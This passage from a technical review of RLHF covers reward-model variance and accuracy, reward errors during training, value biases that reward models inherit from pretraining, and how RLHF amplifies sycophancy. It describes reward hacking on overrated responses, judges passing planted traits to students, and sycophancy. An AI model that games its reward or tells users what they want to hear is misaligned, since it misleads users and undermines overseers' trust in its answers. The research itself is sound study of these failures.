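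According to the second theorem, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can raise it quickly. In the proof, the accurate model gives all responses nearly the same score. The inaccurate one gives a top score to a single good response and low scores, in the wrong order, to everything else. Training then only has to make that one response more likely, which takes time at most proportional to one divided by the response's starting probability. It could take a hundred times as long from a probability of 0.01 percent as from 1 percent. The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so it implies only that accuracy doesn't determine speed, not that accurate reward models are slow.

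The third theorem concerns two reward models and two families of starting policies, all with the same average gold reward. Each reward model gives a high score to one good response and the same low score to everything else. Policies in the first family give the first model's high-scoring response a substantial probability and the second model's at most $1/T^2$. Training these policies takes a bounded time with the first model and at least a time proportional to $T$ with the second. The results are reversed for the second family. The fast cases in both theorems also require a sufficiently small penalty coefficient.

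None of this applies to best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Best-of-N selects the highest-ranked response, so the size of the gaps between scores makes no difference.

### Reward variance in practice

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a stronger reward model supplied the gold reward; here it was the open model ArmoRM. They trained five proxies on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For each proxy, they replaced the dataset's responses with pairs of the starting policy's own responses, called on-policy pairs, on a different number of prompts. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the training prompts. It still ranked the responses to each prompt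 correctly, but its scores for responses to the same prompt barely differed on that half.

The researchers put all the scores on a common scale, with a standard deviation of 1 across all prompts and responses together. A reward variance of 0.63 therefore means that about 63 percent of the variation was between responses to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
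|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of training, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in gold reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback responses. The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself, which had lower variance than any of the five proxies.

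Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the proxies, the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gold gain after one epoch better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

The 0.83 correlation between variance and gold reward is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only six reward models and the one designed to have low variance strongly influences it. In four further comparisons with Pythia-1B, which changed the fine-tuning data, the gold model or the way of scaling rewards, variance still correlated at 0.66 to 0.94 with the proxy gain, but at only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gold gain. Variance thus predicts how fast a policy will increase its proxy reward much better than it predicts whether the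 gold reward will improve.

The low-variance model is also somewhat artificial. The experiment used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within each group, so it would largely undo a reduction that applies equally to all responses to a prompt, but it couldn't separate responses that the reward model scores the same.

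Razin and colleagues then trained several starting policies with four public reward models. These are the gains in gold reward after two epochs, with the largest in each row in bold:

| Starting policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.173 | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.131 | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.094 |
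| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | **0.320** | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.248 | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.243 |

The best reward model depended on the starting policy, even between two versions of Llama-3.2-1B that differed only in their later training. Some of the differences are small, and the gap between the top two reward models for Pythia-1B is within the variation between runs. But RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best of the four reward models for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and produced the smallest gain for the Instruct version.

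RM-Gemma-2B shows why high variance isn't enough. It had the highest variance for every policy in the table and produced the largest gain in proxy reward each time. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' own responses, and its gain in gold reward was the lowest in four of the five rows.

### How a mediocre response can delay the best one

Reward variance is a single number for a prompt, so it doesn't show which responses gain probability. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, follow the individual responses. They study a simplified policy that describes each response by a list of numbers, its feature vector, and computes the response's logit as a weighted sum of those numbers. When the feature vectors are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, training on one response doesn't directly change another's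 logit. The logit $z_t(y)$ of a response then grows at its probability times its advantage:

$$\frac{d}{dt} z_t(y) = \pi_t(y)\, A_t(y), \qquad A_t(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[r(y')\big]$$

In the earlier example, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the average reward is $0.19 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.105$. If the reward model instead scores the mediocre response 0, as in the last column, the average falls to 0.01.

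| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Advantage | Initial logit growth | Growth if mediocre is scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.80 | 0 | −0.105 | −0.084 | −0.008 |
| Mediocre | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.075 | −0.002 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

The best response has more than twice the advantage of the mediocre one, but the mediocre one is 19 times as likely, so its logit grows about eight times as fast at first. If the reward model scores the mediocre response 0, only the best response's logit grows.

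Solving the equation over time with the correct rewards shows that the probability of the best response first rises from 1 to 1.4 percent while the poor response becomes less likely. It then falls to about 0.6 percent as the mediocre response rises above 98 percent. The average reward is now close to 0.5, so the mediocre response has almost no advantage left. The best response has a large advantage but is very rare, so it takes more than 400 units of time to reach 50 percent, compared with about 66 if the mediocre response is scored 0.

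The false score helps only if training lasts long enough, so a developer planning a short run would do better with the correct rewards. After 20 units of time, the policy trained on the correct rewards averages a gold reward of about 0.45, because it has largely switched from poor to mediocre responses, while the policy trained on the false score averages about 0.12.

Choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would also have been a mistake for a long run. The initial variance is 0.046 with the correct rewards and 0.010 with the false score, but with the correct rewards it falls to about 0.003 once the policy concentrates on the mediocre response. Shang and colleagues note the same pattern in their theorem, where the reward that trains the policy faster has the lower initial variance.

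Their theorem compares how long training on the correct rewards and training on the false score take to get close to the highest possible gold reward. If the best response starts with a small enough probability $p$, the correct rewards need at least a time proportional to $p^{-14/13}$, while the false score needs at most a time proportional to $p^{-1}$. The difference between the two times can be arbitrarily large, but the ratio of these bounds grows slowly. Making the best response a thousand times rarer increases the ratio by a factor of only 1.7. The theorem also requires the mediocre response to dominate from the start. If that response has a reward of 0.5, the poor responses can have at most 5 percent of the probability. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the example above, where they have 80 percent, even though the equation gives the same kind of delay.

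In simulations with five responses, a mediocre response had a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 50 percent. The best response, with a reward of 1, started at 5, 10 or 15 percent. The lower its starting probability, the longer the policy stalled on the mediocre response. Training on samples instead of exact gradients gave similar results.

Responses from a real language model share words and ideas, so their feature vectors aren't at right angles. Shang and colleagues show that this can strengthen or reverse the effect. If the mediocre and best responses have opposed features, learning the mediocre one makes the best one less likely, and the policy may never reach it. If they have similar features, learning the mediocre one can help. For example, a nearly complete proof may be a step toward a complete one, and scoring it 0 could prevent the policy from ever finding the complete proof.

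### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

From this analysis, Shang and colleagues classify a reward model's errors by their effect on the gold reward during training. Where an error falls often depends on the starting probabilities:

| Error | Effect | Role of the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| A poor response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: can lead to reward hacking | The more likely the response is, the sooner it gains probability |
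| A poor response gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall on it | Applies if the response starts out more likely than the best one |
| A response has a wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign: the response loses probability anyway | Depends on the policy's average; harmful if the response is actually the best |
| A very unlikely response has a wrong score | Benign in short training | Applies because the response is unlikely |
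| A mediocre response gets a low score | Can be beneficial: the policy isn't diverted to it | Applies if the response starts out more likely than the best one |

The same score can be harmful for one policy and harmless for another. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 to a confident but empty answer. If a policy's average score is 0.1 and it often writes such answers, training will make them more common. The same reward model will train a stronger policy, with an average of 0.7, to stop writing them.

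Shang and colleagues tested the second kind of harmful error with verifiable rewards. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and added two requirements to each, such as starting the response with a verb. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met the two about equally often, both schemes tended to work.

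Even where the all-or-nothing reward beat partial credit, it taught both requirements in only about half of the runs, and in the others the model learned neither. Success depended on whether the model produced enough fully correct responses early on. With some other pairs of requirements, partial credit taught both quickly despite a large initial difference between them, while the all-or-nothing reward failed.

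A learned reward model gives graded scores to almost everything, so it resembles the partial-credit scheme. The same diversion therefore seems likely in RLHF, but this experiment doesn't show how common it is.

### Errors on rare responses

An error on a very unlikely response hardly matters in short training because the response's logit grows in proportion to its probability. With sampled gradients, the policy may never generate the response. Shang and colleagues prove that the error stays negligible even with exact gradients, which include every response. If two reward functions differ only on a set of responses with a small enough starting probability, the policies trained on them remain nearly identical up to a chosen time.

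The guarantee is very cautious. Suppose the feature vectors have length 1, the scores differ by at most 1 point, and we want the two policies to stay within 0.01 of each other in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. To guarantee this for one unit of time, the misjudged responses must start with a combined probability below about one in a million. For two units, the limit is about 4 in 100 billion. An error can stay harmless for much longer than the theorem guarantees, but later harm is still possible under the theorem.

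The responses A, B and C from the discussion of the converged optimum show how harm arises later in training. Their initial probabilities are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, although C's gold reward is 0. The average proxy reward is therefore 0.32. At the start, B's logit grows at $0.29 \times 0.68 = 0.197$ and C's at $0.01 \times 2.68 = 0.027$. B's logit grows about seven times as fast even though C has the higher score. The KL penalty doesn't affect these initial rates, because its gradient is zero while the policy equals the reference. Early training therefore mostly moves probability from A to B, which raises the gold reward.

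The converged optimum has no such delay, and at $\beta = 0.25$ it gives C 99 percent of the probability. As training approaches this optimum, C becomes more likely, which makes its logit grow faster, and B's advantage disappears once the average reward rises above 1. The same error on C can therefore be negligible or ruin the policy, depending on the number of training steps.

A low starting probability slows the learning of good responses in the same way. In the earlier example with the mediocre response scored 0, training would take about nine times as long if the best response started at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. The policy may never learn a behavior that it almost never produces at the start, as the section on behaviors added to or removed from the model before training shows.

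### Choosing a reward model for a given policy

Ranking accuracy treats every misordered pair as equally harmful. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy, which counts an example as correct if every rejected response scores below either the preferred response or the policy's average proxy reward for that prompt. They reason that responses below the average should lose probability even if the reward model misranks them. Estimating the average requires a few samples from the policy (ten per prompt in their experiments), which take little compute compared with a training run. A second variant also gives more weight to examples whose responses are likely under the policy.

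The team trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models and again used ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than standard accuracy at predicting which reward model would give the largest gold gain. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help. Even with the new measures, the rank correlation with the gold gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

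Results for two of the reward models show how much these measures miss. Standard accuracy was 83 percent for internlm2-1_8b-reward and 85 percent for GRM-Llama3.2-3B, whichever policy they trained:

| Starting policy | Gold gain with internlm2 | Harm-aware accuracy of internlm2 | Gold gain with GRM-Llama | Harm-aware accuracy of GRM-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.281 | 85% | +0.218 | 88% |
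| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.220 | 89% | +0.374 | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | 85% | +0.457 | 90% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | 83% | +2.257 | 85% |

For OLMo, internlm2 was the best of all 13 reward models. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it sharply lowered the gold reward, while each of the other 12 raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. Yet internlm2's harm-aware accuracy was 85 percent for both policies. A loss of this size suggests that training led the policy to responses that the reward model badly overrates. A fixed set of preference pairs may not contain such responses, in which case no count of errors on those pairs would reveal the problem.

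The choice of test prompts also matters. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark for reward models, instead of on the training prompts, accuracy predicted the gold gains much less well and correlated negatively with them. Accuracy can also depend on the source of the responses. Of the five Pythia proxies, the one trained without any on-policy pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses, at 76 percent, and the least accurate on the policy's own, at 59 percent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) concludes more generally that a reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that optimization will lead the policy to produce, and that accuracy on existing comparisons doesn't establish this.

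## What reward models inherit from their own pretraining

A reward model is a fine-tuned language model, so it starts with weights from pretraining and any instruction tuning. Pretraining therefore affects RLHF in two ways, through the policy's starting probabilities and through the reward. The KL penalty can't separate what annotators contributed to a score from what pretraining contributed.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on two families of open language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual freedom and achievement, while Gemma-based ones gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The difference appeared even when both were trained on the same preference comparisons.

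### Scoring every one-word answer

The study builds on exhaustive token search, a method from the same group's earlier paper, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). The researchers ask a question that calls for a very short answer, and the reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the complete response. Because the method involves no sampling, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

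For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one trained by the same developer on the same preference data scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27 percent of the variance among their token rankings.

For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues used ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They measured the models' values with a dictionary, compiled and validated by psychologists, of words for agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the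 worst. To limit computation, they scored only the dictionary words on these prompts.

When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. The effects were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between group means in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. The reversal rules out the simpler explanation that Llama-based models score agency words highly regardless of the prompt.

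Communion words outnumbered agency words, on average, among the ten highest-scoring tokens for both Gemma-based and Llama-based models, but the gap was smaller for Llama. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less consistent results. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a tendency to rate them as good.

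### Tracing the difference to the language models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues looked at the log probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts, so the difference existed before instruction tuning.

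To compare the two models over their whole shared vocabulary, the researchers treated the gap between them as a reward. Solving the formula for the converged optimum for the reward gives

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. If RLHF started from model 1 and reached the exact optimum for this reward, it would produce model 2. DPO relies on the same relation, but here the two models come from different companies. The formula holds for any two models that give some probability to the same responses, so it doesn't imply that one developed from the other.

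The raw log ratio is a poor guide to behavior because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that a meaningless token has a probability of $10^{-20}$ under Gemma and $10^{-12}$ under Llama. Its log ratio is 18.4. If "Freedom" has a probability of 5 percent under Gemma and 60 percent under Llama, its log ratio is only 2.5. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

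$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\pi_1(y \mid x) + \pi_2(y \mid x)\big)\,\log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

The weighted score is about 0.8 for "Freedom" and about $10^{-11}$ for the meaningless token. As a check, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words associated with authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared this copy with the original, the ten words received the ten highest weighted scores.

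The implicit reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B was highest for the token "Freedom". It was second-lowest for "Love" and lowest for a Markdown formatting mark, so the measure also picks up differences in formatting. The researchers then compared instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of many sizes, up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size, though this comparison used only one prompt.

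### How much preference data it takes

The public reward models differed in both base model and training recipe. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings.

In the first pair of runs, which used about 77,000 comparisons from the public Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first third of training as the two models moved toward each other, and then persisted. The Gemma-based model came to rank agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rank "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. The comparisons seem to have carried some information about these words, but not enough to determine their ranking.

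More comparisons reduced the gap further. The researchers trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback, and needed about 100,000 to remove most of the gap. The source of the data mattered little. For scale, OpenAI's 2020 summarization project used about 65,000 comparisons in total.

The threshold of 100,000 comparisons doesn't hold for every model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct leaned toward communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap didn't narrow over about 100,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues also examined two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, that had learned from more than 630,000 comparisons. These still showed a large gap, perhaps because their training included a term that preserves the network's ability to generate text and could also preserve its biases. But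 the team trained its own models with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additions, so full fine-tuning might remove more of the bias.

Developers usually build reward models from instruction-tuned models, so reward models inherit from post-training as well as pretraining. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B, two post-trained versions of the same pretrained model. The reward models had different strengths, which suggests that abilities from post-training carry over. Inherited abilities can matter more than size, since reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct judged mathematics better than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

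Most users don't ask for a one-word answer about the greatest thing ever. In the 2025 paper, an automated search for high-scoring answers of several tokens found the same qualitative patterns, but the evidence on ordinary responses is weaker and concerns style rather than values. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score 4,800 responses to real user prompts and measured how much more typical each response was of one language model than of a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for particular language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16 percent of the variance in reward ranks. Reward models can evidently favor or penalize the style of a model family, even one other than their own. Raters' preference for typical text, discussed in the section on loss of diversity,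 may be one source of these correlations.

### Does the bias reach the policy?

Christian and colleagues argue that the biases will show up in language models trained on these scores, but they didn't train any policies. They also report differences in rank, whereas the optimal policy at convergence depends on differences in score divided by $\beta$.

Suppose a policy starts out three times as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love". If the reward model scores "Freedom" 0.2 points higher, the odds at the optimum depend strongly on $\beta$:

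| Penalty coefficient β | Reward model favors "Freedom" by 0.2 | Reward model favors "Love" by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 to 1 for "Freedom" | 2.5 to 1 for "Freedom" |
| 0.2 | 8 to 1 for "Freedom" | 1.1 to 1 for "Freedom" |
| 0.05 | 164 to 1 for "Freedom" | 18 to 1 for "Love" |

A small inherited bias could have almost no effect or dominate the answer. When the policy and the reward model come from the same language model, as they often do, their biases are likely to point the same way and reinforce each other. A reward model from another model family might offset the policy's bias or add a different one.

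Developers have a performance reason to build the reward model and the policy from related models. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO, and downstream scores dropped significantly when the reward model had a different starting point from the policy. Scores dropped even with reward models built on Llama Instruct models, which belong to the same wider family as the policy. The experiment measured performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding, so it doesn't show whether the mismatch changed the policy's values.

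*BiasReducer* (2026) provides direct evidence that other reward-model biases reach the policy. It trained two small policies with GRPO, using either an original reward model built on Mistral-7B or a version edited to reduce its biases. The edited version produced policies that were less verbose and less sycophantic. But the experiment doesn't establish that those biases came from the reward model's pretraining, since a reward model can also learn them from preference data.

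Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether one model can pass a preference to another through scores alone. They used a prompt or fine-tuning to make a judge model favor one animal, then trained a small "student" model with GRPO on the judge's scores. The student wrote only lists of numbers or invented syllables and never saw text from the judge. They repeated each run with a judge that favored a different animal, so they could subtract the changes that any judge would cause.

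In 17 of 48 settings, the student's probabilities shifted detectably toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, about a 7 percent change in the relative probability of the two animals' names, and often didn't change the student's answers. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. In further tests, undesirable traits that they had given to judges did appear in the students' answers.

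These results make it more plausible that an inherited bias could reach a policy, especially one from the same family. However, Kim and Choi planted the preferences, and their reward was the judge's log probability of the text instead of a score learned from comparisons. A bias also has a more obvious route to the policy in ordinary RLHF, because responses to users often express values openly and the reward model can score those values directly.

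A more direct test would be to train copies of the same policy, some with a Llama-based reward model and others with a Gemma-based one that had learned from the same comparisons, then compare the values in the policies' ordinary responses. The matched reward models that Christian and colleagues trained would suit this test.

### Values that persist from the starting policy

The evidence is stronger for the other route, through the policy's own starting probabilities. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked the instruction-tuned models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B through preference training with two datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO).

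At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the models short stories in which someone asks for an opinion, for example about a cake that the speaker privately rates from 1 to 5 stars. The model chose among eight replies, which were four descriptions and their negations. The team then fitted an equation from research on human politeness, in which the probability of a reply $u$, given the speaker's true opinion $s$, is

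$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\!\Big(\alpha\big[\omega_{\text{inf}}\, U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\, U_{\text{pre}}\big]\Big)$$

The three utilities $U$ measure how well the reply conveys the opinion, how good it should make the listener feel, and how well it shows the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights $\omega$ describe the trade-off among them, and $\alpha$ sets how consistently the speaker chooses the reply with the highest total.

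The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Training on HH-RLHF led to more weight on the listener's feelings, while UltraFeedback led to more weight on information. But with either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen kept a higher weight on information and a lower weight on self-presentation than Llama. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so the persistent difference between those policies came from their starting points.

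One measure, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker projects, did converge to a similar value in all four PPO runs, while the two models stayed apart under DPO. The shared reward model may have caused this convergence, although Murthy and colleagues trained for only one epoch and didn't test this explanation.

*Value Drifts* traces more of the starting policy's values to supervised fine-tuning. In that study, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the share of supportive answers instead.

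Later preference training on standard datasets usually changed these positions less. With PPO on UltraFeedback, support rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, though 20 points is not negligible. They attribute the small changes mainly to the datasets, in which preferred and rejected responses usually take similar positions and differ in style.

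The researchers then created pairs of responses that took opposite positions. PPO still barely moved the Llama model's answers on immigration, whichever side the pairs favored, and Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. If a reward model trained on these pairs had so little effect, a modest inherited bias would probably have even less under the same penalty. But weakening the penalty with a smaller $\beta$ allowed larger changes, so the result is less reassuring for runs with a weak penalty.

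When the comparisons favored immigration, DPO on the same pairs raised support for it by 53 points. *Where do LLM values come from* also found large changes from DPO in the public training stages of Olmo 3 7B. The study used about 44,000 queries that each implicitly set one value against another. The model's ranking of 265 values changed most during instruction tuning and DPO, and much less during the final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Instruction tuning moved safety-related values up the ranking, and DPO moved them back down. Many values rose and fell with the model's general tendency to refuse requests, so the 265 rankings reflect far fewer than 265 independent changes.

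## How RLHF amplifies sycophancy already present in the model

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse a user's stated false beliefs. For example, a model is sycophantic if it answers "Canberra" to a neutral question about Australia's capital but agrees with a user who writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney". If it names Sydney in both cases, the error comes from a gap in its knowledge. Some researchers also use the word for flattery and emotional validation.

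Sycophancy can enter through both the policy and the reward, like the value biases that reward models inherit from pretraining. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models tended to repeat a user's views back before any RLHF. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues later found that people, and the preference models trained on their choices, sometimes favored a sycophantic answer over a correct one. Other studies found more sycophancy after RLHF, but most of this evidence was observational and could not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

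*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how annotators' choices affect the reward and how the reward then affects the policy. Its central result applies to any measurable trait of a response, including sycophancy.

### The covariance rule

Let $g(y)$ measure a trait of response $y$, for example 1 if the response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty coefficient. To keep $\beta$ for the coefficient itself, let $\eta = 1/\beta$ be the weight on reward. For a single prompt, the closed-form optimum is then

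$$\pi_\eta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z(\eta)}$$

As $\eta$ rises, the logarithm of the numerator grows at the rate $r(y)$. The logarithm of $Z$ grows at the average reward under the current policy, so

$$\frac{d}{d\eta} \log \pi_\eta(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r]$$

Multiplying both sides by $\pi_\eta(y)\,g(y)$ and summing over all responses gives the rate at which the trait's average changes:

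$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}\big[g\,(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(g, r)$$

A trait therefore becomes more common as long as it has a positive covariance with reward under the current policy. For a yes-or-no trait with frequency $p$, let $\mu_1$ be the mean reward of responses that have it and $\mu_0$ the mean of those that don't. The covariance is then

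$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(g, r) = p(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero if the model never agrees or always agrees, and largest when it agrees half the time.

Suppose that the model agrees with a false belief in 20 percent of its responses and that the reward depends only on agreement, with a gap of 0.5 points in its favor. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this corresponds to annotators choosing the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time. The frequency at first rises by $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.08$ per unit of $\eta$, and the rate increases as $p$ approaches one half. The optimum multiplies the initial odds of agreement by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which gives the second column below:

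| Penalty coefficient β | Starts at 20%, gap of +0.5 | Starts at 2%, gap of +0.5 | Starts at 20%, gap of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 3% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 75% | 0.2% |

If a model is already sycophantic in a minority of its responses, a modest preference for sycophancy in the reward is enough to make it sycophantic in most of them. Shapira and colleagues say that this amplification effectively disappears when the starting policy is confident in its knowledge, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. The third column supports this when the penalty is strong but not when it is weak: at $\beta = 0.1$, a model that initially agreed in 1 out of 50 responses agrees in 3 out of 4.

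The rule describes how the optimal policy changes as the penalty weakens, not how the policy changes during training, when rare responses gain probability more slowly.

### When the direction reverses

If reward also varies among the agreeing responses, training can eventually increase agreement even when the initial gap in average reward favors correction. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while 95 percent of the agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5 percent, perhaps the most charming, score 3. The agreeing responses then average 0.15, which is 0.85 points less than the corrections. With a starting rate of 20 percent, agreement falls to about 14 percent as $\beta$ decreases to 1.3. At that point, the high-scoring responses make up a third of the agreeing ones and have raised their average to 1, closing the gap. Agreement then rises to 42 percent at $\beta = 0.5$ and 97 percent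 at $\beta = 0.25$.

A developer who tested this reward with a strong penalty would conclude that it reduced sycophancy. To predict the total change for a given $\beta$, Shapira and colleagues compare exponential averages instead of ordinary ones:

$$m_a = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\big|\, g(y) = a\big]$$

Agreement rises above its starting rate exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. The exponential gives extreme scores more weight as $\beta$ shrinks, so a few overrated responses can reverse the result.

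Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, with the response's rank in place of its reward. If $U(y)$ is the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than $y$, and there are no ties, the trait's average changes by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g, U^{N-1})$. If every agreeing response scored higher than every correction, even slightly, the selected answer would agree whenever at least one sample did. For a reference policy that agrees 20 percent of the time, that would happen 59 percent of the time with 4 samples and 97 percent with 16.

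### Bias in the comparisons

For a learned reward, the obvious source of the reward gap is the comparison data. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one bear directly on the gap. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs drawn from the reference policy. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators correctly and the reward model fits their preferences perfectly, this average equals the mean reward gap under that policy.

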